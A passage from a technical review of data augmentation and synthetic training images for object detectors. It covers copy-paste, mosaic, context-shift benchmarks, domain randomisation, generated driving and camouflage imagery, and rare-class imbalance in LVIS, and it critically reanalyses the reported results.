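The benefit also depends on what other augmentation the detector gets. In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) used large scale jittering, which randomly resizes each image to between 0.1 and 2 times its original size. They found that adding mixup gave no further improvement when they trained on all of COCO. Mixup helped only when they had little training data.

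### Mosaic

Mosaic arranges several photographs, usually four, in a grid and takes a random crop the size of one photograph. For example, four images of 640 by 640 pixels make a grid of 1,280 by 1,280. A crop that starts 320 pixels from the left and 200 from the top contains a piece of each photograph, and the two upper pieces are larger than the two lower ones.

The software moves each box twice, first into the grid and then into the crop. For example, a box in the top-right photograph might run from 100 to 180 horizontally and from 300 to 400 vertically. In the grid, it runs from 740 to 820 horizontally, because that photograph starts at pixel 640. In the crop, it runs from 420 to 500 horizontally and from 100 to 200 vertically. The software must also clip or drop boxes that cross the edge of the crop, as with any other crop.

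According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, mosaic weakens the link between objects and backgrounds and gives each training batch more variety. The first effect is probably limited, because an object in the middle of its piece keeps its original surroundings. For example, a cow may have a kitchen to its right but still be standing on grass. It is hard to say how much mosaic contributes by itself, since developers often measure it together with mixup, as in the YOLOX detector's ablation.

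### Copy-paste

Copy-paste transfers only the object. Ghiasi and colleagues use a simple version:

1. Pick two training images at random, and randomly resize and flip each.
2. Choose a random subset of the objects in one image and cut them out along their masks, which mark exactly which pixels belong to each object.
3. Paste them into the other image: new image = α × source + (1 − α) × target, where α is 1 on the pasted objects and 0 elsewhere.
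4. Add the labels of the pasted objects, delete the labels of objects that are now completely hidden, and trim the masks and boxes of those that are partly hidden.

If a pasted sofa covers the left 40 pixels of a dog 100 pixels wide, the dog's bounding box shrinks to 60 pixels wide. If the sofa covers only the dog's middle, the box stays the same because the head and tail still mark its ends.

Masks are slow to draw, taking annotators 22 hours per 1,000 for COCO, and many detection datasets have only boxes. In *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid generated approximate masks from boxes and still improved detection.

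Across seven models, copy-paste raised box AP on COCO by an average of 1.3 points on top of large scale jittering. With only a tenth of the training images, the gain was 4.8 points. On LVIS, copy-paste helped rare classes most. Their mask AP, which measures how well the predicted masks fit, rose from 26.0 to 32.1 for the largest model and by 2.7 to 4.3 points for three smaller ones. In a separate setup without a second training stage for rebalancing, copy-paste raised rare-class mask AP from 9.7 to 12.8. Repeat factor sampling, which samples images of rare classes more often, reached 15.4, and the two together reached 18.4.

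Copy-paste does not slow down the finished detector, but training may take longer. Ghiasi and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, which took 576 passes through the data with copy-paste and large scale jittering, compared with 96 with ordinary jittering. Copy-paste also helped, though less, on the usual schedules of 24 or 36 passes. All these scores come from test images like the training images, so they don't measure how much copy-paste closes the gap between test and field performance.

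### Random or plausible places

Ghiasi and colleagues paste objects anywhere, so a giraffe can appear beside a footballer of the same height. Two years earlier, in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) found that random placement lowered accuracy. They trained a separate detector for each of the 20 PASCAL classes on 1,464 images. The detectors averaged an AP50 of 58.0 with ordinary augmentation and 56.9 after randomly placed objects were added.

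To fix this, they used a second network to predict which class of object belongs in a blanked-out box from the pixels around it. For each training image, they tried 200 random boxes, kept those where the network scored some class above 0.8, and pasted matching objects there. This raised average AP50 to 62.0. When they trained one detector on all 20 classes, which gave it far more labelled objects to learn from, the gain over ordinary augmentation was only 1.3 points.

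The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Ghiasi and colleagues trained on 118,000 COCO images, in which the detector still saw many objects in their normal places. The effect of random placement also varied by class. It raised AP50 from 48.8 to 55.1 for birds, which appear against many backgrounds, but lowered it from 47.8 to 41.9 for boats and from 61.0 to 45.3 for tables, whose backgrounds vary less.

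Later methods are designed to make placement more plausible while keeping variety. *Enrich the content of the image Using Context-Aware Copy Paste* (2024) criticises random pasting for ignoring which objects occur together, and uses a model that describes each image in a sentence. Developers of wildlife-camera detectors can likewise match pasted animals to their habitat.

### Paste edges

A pasted object often has a sharp outline or a thin fringe of its old background, and its lighting may not match the scene. If only the labelled objects have such edges, a detector can lower its training loss by finding the edges instead of the objects. This doesn't help it detect objects in real photographs, which don't have these edges.

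Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) provide the clearest evidence for this problem in *Cut, Paste and Learn*. They trained detectors entirely on pasted images to find particular grocery products, such as one brand of rice, and tested them on real kitchen photographs.

| How the pasted objects were blended | AP50 on real images |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
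| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different methods | 73.7 |
| The same, plus unlabelled pasted objects | 76.2 |

Poisson blending did worse than no blending, so smoother composites do not necessarily train better detectors. Varying the blending worked better because the detector could not rely on a single kind of edge to identify an object. The unlabelled objects helped further, probably because they put paste edges on things that the detector had to ignore. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar pattern, with raw pasting doing worst and four kinds of blending used together doing best.

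Other experiments found little harm. Ghiasi and colleagues saw no benefit from blending. Dvornik and colleagues enlarged every labelled object slightly and pasted it back over itself, so that each had artificial edges but the right surroundings. On the first five PASCAL classes, average AP50 went from 50.7 to 51.6. When they instead placed every training example of a class in a random background, it fell to 33.8. (These averages are recalculated from the scores for each class, because the published baseline average does not match them.)

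The amount of real data is again a likely explanation. Ghiasi and colleagues pasted objects into photographs that already contained real labelled objects, so a detector that looked only for paste edges would have missed the real ones and had a high loss. In *Cut, Paste and Learn* every labelled object had been pasted. All of Dvornik and colleagues' objects also had artificial edges, but the researchers varied the blending at random. Paste edges therefore seem to be a serious problem mainly when all the labelled objects are pasted in the same way.

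Dwibedi and colleagues also tested their detectors in different rooms, which is closer to field use. A detector trained on real photographs from one set of kitchens scored 41.9 on a second dataset, and adding pasted images raised this to 51.1. Similar detectors scored above 80 on the original kitchens, so the pasted images closed at most about a quarter of the gap. A detector trained on the pasted images and a tenth of the real photographs scored 43.2, slightly more than the one trained on all the real photographs alone. The researchers attribute much of the benefit to viewing angles missing from the real photographs, so new backgrounds account for only part of it.

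### Changing the surroundings in place

*InterAug* (Thopalli, Devi S and Thiagarajan, 2023) leaves every object where it is and alters the area around it. For each object, it picks a second object at random, draws the smallest rectangle that contains both bounding boxes, and removes the second box from it. It then applies a random transformation, such as blur, noise or a change of contrast, to the remaining area. In other training steps, it alters the whole rectangle or only the part outside both boxes. The second object changes each time, so the altered area does too, but it always lies near the first object, and much of the scene stays unchanged.

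Three detectors were fine-tuned on BDD100K road images and tested on weather, scene types and times of day missing from training. The table gives AP50 for the same transformations applied to three areas.

| Detector and shift | Whole image | Inside the boxes | InterAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, new weather | 37.4 | 31.2 | 40.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, new time of day | 29.2 | 21.6 | 32.2 |
| RetinaNet, new weather | 44.2 | 41.4 | 47.0 |
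| RetinaNet, new time of day | 38.4 | 31.9 | 40.6 |
| DETR, new weather | 27.4 | 26.8 | 32.2 |
| DETR, new time of day | 24.5 | 23.7 | 30.3 |

Across all the shifts, InterAug gained 3.2 points over whole-image augmentation with Faster R-CNN, 2.5 with RetinaNet and 6.0 with DETR. Altering only the pixels inside the bounding boxes did worst. Thopalli and colleagues attribute this to the boxes including more background around some objects than others. The altered rectangles may also reveal exactly where the labels are, much as paste edges do.

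These are real changes of condition, so the gains are more relevant than those on ordinary test images. But training covered only about 80,000 images in total, fewer than two passes through the data, and the weak DETR scores suggest that the baselines were still improving. The share of the gap closed is also unknown without scores on familiar conditions.

### Five current detectors in unfamiliar surroundings

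Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, measured how much current detectors depend on context. They made two kinds of changes to 4,952 COCO validation images. In the first, they moved, rotated, shrank or enlarged one object and used an inpainting network to fill the hole it left. In the second, they kept the objects and replaced the background with a plain colour, a colour gradient, blurry noise or a photograph of another place. They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE, all trained on ordinary COCO images.

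To choose new places systematically, they calculated how strongly each class goes with each type of scene, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log₂ P(o, p)

Here P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the type of place, and P(o, p) the share that have both. If an object appears in 10% of photographs and a place in 1%, they would appear together in 0.1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.8%, eight times as often, the NPMI is 3 / 6.97 = 0.43. A value of 0 means no association, and negative values mean the two tend not to occur together. The NPMI is 0.87 for pizza and pizzerias, and −0.18 for pizza and zen gardens.

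Their main score, the relative area under the severity curve (rAUC), averages AP50 over the different strengths of a change and divides it by AP50 on the original images. A value of 1 means no loss. Suppose a detector scores 80 on the originals and 70, 60 and 40 at three evenly spaced strengths. The curve's average height is 65 between the first two strengths and 50 between the last two, so 57.5 overall, and the rAUC is 57.5 / 80 = 0.72. The table gives means over the five detectors, and its scores for moved, rotated and resized objects count only the altered object.

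| Change | rAUC | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 0.94 | +16% | −20% |
| Object enlarged | 1.05 | −8% | +5% |
| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106% | −18% |
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +93% | +6% |
| Plain colour background | 0.95 | +13% | −41% |
| Gradient background | 0.91 | +20% | −37% |
| Noise background | 0.82 | +32% | −52% |
| Photograph of another place | 0.86 | +162% | −47% |

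The largest increase in missed objects was 227%, for Faster R-CNN with photographs of other places as backgrounds. With that increase, a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33. The same change raised misses by 90% for Deformable DETR, the least affected of the five detectors. This test used 1,079 images with one object each. In a broader test that included images with several objects, misses rose by 24% to 72%.

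Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar context makes detectors overlook objects rather than confuse them with others. In the most mismatched fifth of object-place pairs, the share of objects with a box in roughly the right position, at any confidence, fell by 22.5%. When there was such a box, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

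The fall in false alarms is less informative because the new backgrounds gave detectors fewer opportunities for them than the original COCO scenes did. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose replacement photographs with no detectable objects in them, and the plain-colour backgrounds contained nothing to mistake for an object.

Rotating or shrinking an object also changes more than its context. An upside-down cow looks unfamiliar on any background, and a shrunken one has fewer pixels. Moving an object mainly changes its position, and this reduced AP by only 6% on average.

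Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same pattern of losses on new backgrounds at five levels of blending, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, which makes paste edges a less likely cause. They also found that in unaltered COCO photographs, AP was 23% to 35% lower, depending on the detector, for objects in the least typical fifth of settings than for those in the middle fifth. Context may not account for the whole difference, because objects in unusual settings may be smaller or more hidden. Surprisingly, AP was also 6% to 14% lower in the most typical fifth than in the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes and do worse when a scene only partly matches them, but they did not test this directly.

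### Retraining on altered contexts

Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained YOLO26M on COCO with about 11,000 extra images (9% of the training set), altered in one of these ways. The table gives the rAUC on 990 held-out photographs after each change. The mean includes moved objects, which have no column of their own. The detector already scored 0.981 on them without the extra images.

| Extra training images | New backgrounds | Shrunk | Enlarged | Rotated | Mean of all five |
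|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.346 | 0.815 | 1.098 | 0.594 | 0.767 |
| New backgrounds | 0.385 | 0.849 | 1.051 | 0.635 | 0.781 |
| Shrunk objects | 0.356 | 0.935 | 1.015 | 0.619 | 0.776 |
| Enlarged objects | 0.356 | 0.822 | 1.071 | 0.635 | 0.768 |
| Rotated objects | 0.348 | 0.831 | 1.057 | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| Moved objects | 0.352 | 0.842 | 1.059 | 0.655 | 0.784 |

Training on one type of change mostly improved the detector's score on that same change. Training on rotated objects raised the rotation score from 0.594 to 0.823, closing 56% of the gap to 1. It also produced the highest mean across all five tests, 0.816, but almost entirely because of the rotation test. The mean of the other four rose only from 0.810 to 0.814.

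New backgrounds were much harder to learn. Training on them raised the detector's score only from 0.346 to 0.385, closing 6% of the gap. Zlotnikov and colleagues still call this the best training for handling other changes, with a gain of 11.3 percentage points. But they calculated that gain by comparing the retrained detector's mean over four tests with the baseline's mean over five, which includes its very low score on new backgrounds. On the same four tests, the retrained detector's mean is 0.879 and the baseline's is 0.872. They trained each version only once, so a difference this small could be chance.

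The 0.346 is puzzling because the original YOLO26M had an rAUC of 0.93 on new backgrounds in the earlier test. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two tests probably used different images or scoring.

On unaltered photographs, every kind of extra training image reduced missed objects, by 9% to 22%. The retrained detectors also returned 22% to 36% more boxes. The published results for these photographs do not include false alarms, so some of the improvement may come just from returning more boxes.

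### The value of context in the field

An object's surroundings often help identify it correctly. A distant white shape might look equally like a boat or a van, but on open water it is almost certainly a boat. A detector that doesn't use the water as evidence can't tell which it is. Context helps most with small, blurred or partly hidden objects, whose own pixels carry little information.

Removing context can therefore reduce accuracy where objects still appear against their usual backgrounds in the field. The lower accuracy for boats and tables under random pasting is consistent with this, although Dvornik and colleagues had few training images. Ghiasi and colleagues' gains on COCO suggest that a detector with plenty of real examples can train on strange combinations without losing accuracy in ordinary scenes. Developers have little reason to paste boats onto roads for a harbour camera,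 but it makes sense for a car that may come up behind a boat on a trailer, provided that most of the boats in training stay on the water.

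## Synthetic and generated training images

Flipping, repainting and pasting all reuse photographs that developers already have, so they can't produce a flooded street if none of those photographs shows one. Synthetic data, meaning training images made by a graphics simulator or a generative model, can in principle show any scene a developer can describe. These images help only if their bounding boxes are correct and the features that identify objects in them also identify objects in real photographs.

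### Four ways to make an image and its boxes

A graphics simulator builds a scene from 3D models and renders it as a virtual camera would record it. Car makers use simulators for street scenes, and ecologists use them to render animals for wildlife cameras. Because the program stores the size and position of every object, it can calculate the boxes by projecting each object onto the image:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

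In synthetic images, object labels can be computed from the geometry of the scene. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a car 1.8 metres wide is 90 pixels wide at 20 metres and 9 pixels wide at 200 metres. These labels are exact, but they don't always match what human annotators would draw. Unless developers filter them, they include boxes for cars hidden behind walls and for distant specks that no annotator would mark.

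Generative models can produce training images without a 3D scene. Most current ones are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that developers have added to real images. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text description. The image comes without bounding boxes. Developers can label it with an existing detector, or they can draw the boxes first and use a model that generates an image to match them.

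Inpainting changes only part of a photograph. The developer marks a region and names an object, and the model fills the region with that object. Unlike copy-paste, inpainting can match the object's light and shadow to the scene. The marked region serves as a rough bounding box, which a second model or a person needs to tighten. For example, if the region is 200 by 100 pixels and the generated van is 150 by 80, the IoU is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which using inpainting to add vehicles of rare classes to drone images improved detection.

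Editing changes how a photograph looks but keeps its objects, so the original boxes still apply as long as nothing moves or changes size. Xu's night-driving experiment used an editor of this kind, CycleGAN. One part of the network turns day images into night images, and a second part learns to distinguish the results from real night photographs, so training requires real night photographs but no labels for them. A third part turns the generated night images back into day images. Training penalises any difference from the originals, which discourages the first part from losing objects. Newer editors follow written instructions and may need no photographs of the new condition.

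### Domain randomisation

Early attempts to train on simulated images often tried to make the simulator as realistic as possible. In the robotics paper *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin and colleagues instead trained only on simulated images, which they varied so widely that real images would amount to just one more variation. Their method, domain randomisation, randomly sets properties such as lighting, textures, background and object positions for each image, even if the result looks absurd.

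Suppose a simulator always renders tarmac with a brightness between 95 and 105, and cars darker or lighter than that. A detector can then find every car by brightness alone. On real roads, tarmac might range from 60 when wet to 160 in full sun, so this rule fails. If the simulator instead picks the brightness of both tarmac and cars at random between 0 and 255, brightness no longer predicts where the cars are. The detector has to use features that stay the same across the images, such as wheels and outlines, and the real brightness values fall within its training range.

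This is why variety can matter more than realism. Even if a simulator made one kind of tarmac indistinguishable from a photograph, the brightness rule would still work in training and fail on the road. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that, in several studies, adding variation improved transfer to real images more than adding realism did.

*A general approach to bridge the reality-gap* (2020) points out that randomisation lengthens training and may make the task harder than necessary, because the network must also learn to cope with arbitrary variation. It proposes converting images back to one standard appearance before the network processes them. The survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) describes a move towards structured domain randomisation, which limits random variation to plausible scene layouts, for example by keeping cars on the road.

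### The synthetic-to-real gap

A detector trained on synthetic images usually does worse on photographs than one trained on photographs, a difference called the synthetic-to-real gap. In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) trained a Faster R-CNN to find cars in 10,000 street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It reached an AP50 of 43.3 on real images from Cityscapes. A Faster R-CNN trained on real, labelled images scores 70.4, according to an earlier paper they cite.

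Adding a small number of real images to the synthetic ones often helps a great deal. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay and colleagues used domain randomisation to train detectors for complex real objects and found that fine-tuning on real images afterwards clearly helped. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite similar results for detecting military vehicles, but call the reason for the improvement an open question.

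One possible explanation is that real images expose shortcuts, as they do with paste edges. A detector that relies on a quirk of the rendering, such as slightly too sharp outlines, misses cars in real photographs until it learns to use other features.

Another explanation draws on a study by Ljungqvist and colleagues, cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, which found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differed mainly in their later layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine these into objects. If the early layers already work on photographs, the real images only have to correct how the later layers combine their output, which should take far fewer examples than training the whole network from scratch.

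### PASTA

PASTA is an augmentation designed for one particular weakness of rendered images. Like Fourier mixing, it changes the amplitudes of the waves that make up an image and keeps their phases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that amplitudes at high frequencies, which carry fine detail, vary less in synthetic images than in real ones. They suspect that rendered surfaces such as roads have too little texture. PASTA adds variation where it is missing. For each wave, it computes

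σ = (α × f)ᵏ + β

where f is the wave's frequency on a scale from 0 (the broadest gradients) to 1 (the finest detail). It then multiplies the wave's amplitude by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues set α to 3, k to 2 and β to 0.25. The standard deviation σ is then 0.25 at the lowest frequency, 2.5 halfway up the scale and 9.25 at the top. A broad wave with an amplitude of 100 typically ends up between 75 and 125. A wave halfway up the scale is typically multiplied by a factor between −1.5 and 3.5, and a negative factor swaps its crests and troughs. The scene usually remains recognisable because fine waves in natural images are much weaker than broad ones, so even large changes to fine waves mostly affect texture. If α or k is too high, however, the noise hides the objects.

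The table shows how much of the 27.1-point gap between 43.3 and 70.4 each augmentation closed, with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Augmentation of the game images | AP50 on real images | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.3 | – |
| PASTA | 55.2 | 44% |
| RandAugment | 57.2 | 51% |
| Both | 59.9 | 61% |

These are large gains. The best earlier method for adapting the detector with unlabelled real images had reached only 53.2.

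Targeting high frequencies explains only part of the improvement, however. With the smaller ResNet-50 backbone, the baseline scored 39.4 and PASTA 56.3. A version that perturbed all frequencies equally scored about 52.9, 3.4 points less than PASTA. RandAugment scored 52.8, and ordinary random changes of brightness, contrast and colour scored 51.5. Most of the gain therefore came from strongly altering the game images in almost any way, as domain randomisation would predict, while targeting high frequencies added three to five points.

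### A test on camouflaged vehicles

Editing can also prepare a detector for a specific change that developers expect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this by adding camouflage to photographs of military vehicles. Their 360 training photographs showed 15 classes of vehicle, all without camouflage. They used two image editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide objects from other sensors as well as the eye. Each editor produced 1,080 images, three for every original.

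They then trained a detector, GroundingDINO, on mixtures of original and edited photographs. The mixture that worked best had a quarter of its images edited. The test set was 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of the 15 classes. A detector trained only on the original photographs scored 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles of those seven classes and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones, a gap of 29.8 points.

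Camouflage hides parts of a vehicle, so the edited images might help only because they train the detector on partly hidden objects. To check this, Stein and colleagues trained another detector on photographs in which parallel black bars covered 20% to 40% of the image. The table gives mAP, averaged over three training runs, for the mixtures in which a quarter of the images were altered. The percentages show how much of the gap to the uncamouflaged score of 86.6 was closed.

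| Test photographs | Baseline | Black bars | Flux.2 edits | Qwen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 (14%) | 59.1 (15%) | 74.2 (62%) |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 (31%) | 70.4 (38%) | 74.8 (55%) |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 (worse) | 66.5 (worse) | 70.9 (worse) |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 (19%) | 61.4 (15%) | 69.9 (44%) |

With Qwen's edits, the detector gained 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting, far more than with black bars. Flux.2's edits were no better overall than black bars. Stein and colleagues observed that Flux.2 followed the prompts less closely and preserved the shape of the vehicles less well. When developers know which change to expect, an accurate imitation of it prepares the detector much better than arbitrary occlusion does. Training on camouflaged images did not reduce accuracy on uncamouflaged vehicles.

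Neither editor could produce convincing multi-spectral camouflage from a text prompt, probably because such images are rare in their training data. Stein and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images, each containing a real photograph of a vehicle with multi-spectral camouflage and a copy from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. After this fine-tuning, with edited images making up half of the detector's training mixture, the detector scored 79.8 on multi-spectral camouflage. This was 4.4 points above the baseline and closed 39% of an 11.2-point gap.

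This last result is less certain than the other two. At the same half-and-half mixture, black bars reached 77.3, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs, so the fine-tuned editor's advantage could be due to chance. The multi-spectral photographs also cover only four of the seven classes, so the size of the gap is approximate. Nobody tested whether the 14 real photographs, which were used only to train the editor, would have helped as much in the detector's own training set, although in Xu's experiment a modest number of real night images helped more than generated ones.

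The main result also depends heavily on the share of Qwen edits in the training images. When that share rose from a quarter to half, the score on all camouflage fell from 69.9 to 61.5, slightly below the 62.8 that black bars reached at the same ratio. The evidence favouring one quarter comes from the camouflaged test photographs, so a developer without such photographs could not have used it to choose the ratio. There is also no detector trained on real camouflaged vehicles for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap could be closed.

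In the same experiment, a detector trained entirely on Flux.2 edits scored only 28.4 on ordinary photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. The score rose to 75.9 when the 360 real photographs made up a quarter of the training mixture. Qwen's edits stayed closer to real photographs, and the detector trained on them alone reached 72.4.

These results are for large, close-up vehicles. The detector could usually find them despite the camouflage, but it had difficulty telling similar classes apart. Whether editing helps as much with small or distant objects remains to be tested.

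### Generated driving videos

NVIDIA applied generation to driving on a much larger scale. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, generated videos around existing labels, so that nobody had to label the results:

1. Take the 3D boxes, lane lines and traffic signs from a labelled recording and draw them as the car's camera would have recorded them.
2. Have a language model rewrite the description of the recording for another condition, such as fog or night, without changing the events.
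3. Generate a video with a diffusion model that follows both the drawing and the new description.
4. Discard videos that a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, judges to be visibly faulty.

Each real clip yields seven generated ones, one each for golden hour, morning, night, rain, snow, sun and fog. The real clip's 3D boxes serve as labels for the generated clips.

Ren and colleagues trained BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, to find vehicles in 3D, using real clips with and without generated ones. The table shows a version of AP that tolerates some error in the estimated distance, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the columns marked "plus generated", each pass through the training data included equal numbers of generated and real clips.

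| Test clips | 2,000 real clips | Plus generated | 20,000 real clips | Plus generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 29.9 | 33.7 | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Rain | 28.0 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 46.8 |
| Fog | 26.5 | 30.8 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| Night | 28.5 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 47.8 |

The generated clips improved detection in every condition but hardly narrowed the differences between conditions. With 2,000 real clips, the detector scored 3.4 points lower in fog than overall. Adding generated clips raised its fog score by 4.3 points, but the overall score rose by nearly as much, so fog remained 2.9 points behind. The usual calculation ignores that overall rise and would misleadingly put the share of the gap closed above 100%. With 20,000 real clips, adding generated clips widened the gap from 4.1 to 4.7 points.

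Adding real clips helped much more than adding generated ones. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 real clips, without any generated video, raised the fog score by 15.3 points. With six cameras instead of one, the benefit of generated clips was small and depended on the amount. The fog score was 32.0 without generated clips, 32.8 with one generated clip for every two real ones, and 31.7 with equal numbers of each.

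Ren and colleagues also compared their generated videos with Albumentations, a software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by changing pixels, but only for finding lane lines. In rain, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45.8 with real clips alone, 48.3 with Albumentations and 50.6 with generated clips. In fog, the scores were 52.4, 55.1 and 57.2. Albumentations thus achieved slightly more than half of the gain from generated clips with a tiny fraction of the computation.

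In another comparison, adding generated clips to 1,000 hand-labelled ones raised the detection score by 14.5 points, about as much as a ninefold increase in hand-labelled clips would have. The generated clips were based on the layouts of 52,000 other real recordings, which NVIDIA had labelled automatically. Because the baseline used only the 1,000 hand-labelled clips, some of the gain may come from the additional real traffic layouts rather than the generated pixels.

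### Parking slots on real backgrounds

Generated images can also increase variety within a narrow task. In *Enhancing AVM-based parking-slot detection with synthetic data*, Zhang, Liu and Gao (2026) worked with the bird's-eye images that a parked car assembles from the cameras around it. They used inpainting to erase the markings and other foreground objects from real images, then drew new slots of various shapes, colours and textures on the empty ground. Because the software placed the slots, it could record their positions as labels. A selection procedure then picked the most useful images for training.

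A detector trained only on these images had 1.32% higher precision than one trained only on real images. Combining them with 40% of the real images raised precision by up to 1.74% and recall by up to 1.48%. The combined result is stronger evidence because both measures rose, whereas a detector that gains precision by returning fewer boxes would normally lose recall. The gains are small, though, and the synthetic images had backgrounds from real photographs, which avoided much of the gap between synthetic and real images. Parking slots are also flat painted shapes, which software can imitate more easily than a pedestrian or a deer.

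### The Waymo World Model

In February, Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, announced the Waymo World Model, a generator for rare driving situations. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers.

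Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, for instance to see what would have happened if it had not given way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and other road users, or describe a change in words, such as a different time of day or new weather. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry blocking the road the wrong way round, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

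Waymo published no measurements of the benefit, such as detection scores or a comparison of cars developed with and without the model. Its announcement also reports no test of whether generated elephants produce the same errors as real ones. The company says simulation prepares its cars for rare situations and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, which suggests that testing is at least as important a use of the model as training.

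Testing on generated scenes is better than testing on recordings in one clear way: engineers can add fog to a scene and leave everything else unchanged, so any change in the detector's output must come from the fog. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends found in real ones. But they caution that conclusions from such tests are only as valid as the simulation is faithful, and that a simulated elephant is hard to check against reality because cars so rarely encounter one.

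### Where generated images fail

Automatic labels are least reliable on the images that matter most, because an existing detector used to label generated images will tend to find the easy objects and miss the hard ones. If it misses a heavily camouflaged vehicle, the unboxed vehicle is treated as background in training, and the new detector learns to miss such vehicles too. Stein and colleagues labelled their edited images this way but avoided the problem by having people check and correct the boxes. Manual checking was practical for a few thousand images but would not be for Ren and colleagues' 420,000 generated clips.

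Generating the image around existing boxes avoids this problem, but the generator may leave out a car that the layout contains, so that the label marks a stretch of empty road. The filter that Ren and colleagues used, which rejected 3% of the clips, does not fully protect against this. It checks for distortions, disappearing objects and other visible faults, but it receives only the video, not the layout, so a clean-looking clip in which the car never appeared would pass.

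Image editors can also change the objects they should preserve. When Stein and colleagues asked for camouflage netting on a self-propelled gun, one result had a greatly enlarged barrel and another had no barrel at all. Such errors could matter a lot when classes differ mainly in a few parts. About 10% of the edited images had these or similar faults. Removing them did not consistently change the detector's performance, perhaps because the remaining edits and the real photographs showed enough correct vehicles. The effect might differ with a higher error rate or a smaller share of real images.

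A generator also needs training examples of what it has to produce. Ren and colleagues note that generators trained mainly on driving videos perform poorly on extreme weather and accidents, since these are rare in their training data too. Models such as Genie 3 and NVIDIA's Cosmos are first trained on very large collections of general video, which reduces the problem. Videos of an elephant on a motorway are rare, but videos of elephants and of motorways are both common, so the model only has to combine them. Multi-spectral camouflage was harder because it is rare everywhere. A newly introduced delivery robot or an unusual sensor fault would probably be difficult for the same reason, and there are few real examples of such cases for fine-tuning the generator.

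Finally, someone has to think of a condition before a generator can produce it. The seven versions of each NVIDIA clip cover the weather and times of day that most people would list, but not a dust storm, mud on the lens or a street full of carnival floats. Engineers could request any of these, but they would usually have to learn from field images first that the detector has trouble with them.

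## Rebalancing rare classes

Rebalancing makes the existing examples of a rare class count for more in training, whereas generated images can add new examples. Most of the evidence for rebalancing comes from the LVIS dataset.

### The LVIS dataset

*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) relabelled COCO's photographs with a much longer list of classes. Version 1 has 1,203 classes and about 1.3 million labelled objects in roughly 100,000 training images. A class is rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common if in 11 to 100, and frequent if in more than 100. The rare-class score is the mean AP over the rare classes. Labelling more photographs does not get rid of rare classes, because annotators keep finding new ones.

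Annotators could not check every image for all 1,203 classes, so for each class they confirmed one set of images that contain it and another set, about 1% of the dataset, that do not. The test scores each class only on those two sets, so false alarms on other images do not affect the score.

### Why rare classes score so low

Many detectors give each candidate box a separate score between 0 and 1 for every class. If the box contains an object of the class, training pushes the class's score p up with a force of 1 − p. If it contains anything else, training pushes the score down with a force of p. (These forces are the gradients of the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, with respect to the raw output that the detector converts into p.)

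Suppose a class has 10 of the 1.3 million objects, and the detector gives it a score of 0.001 on all of them. The 10 objects in the class push the score up with a total force of about 10. The others push it down with a total force of about 1,300,000 × 0.001 = 1,300, or 130 times as much. If the detector can't yet tell the class apart from the rest, the score will keep falling until the two forces balance, at a score of about 0.000008.

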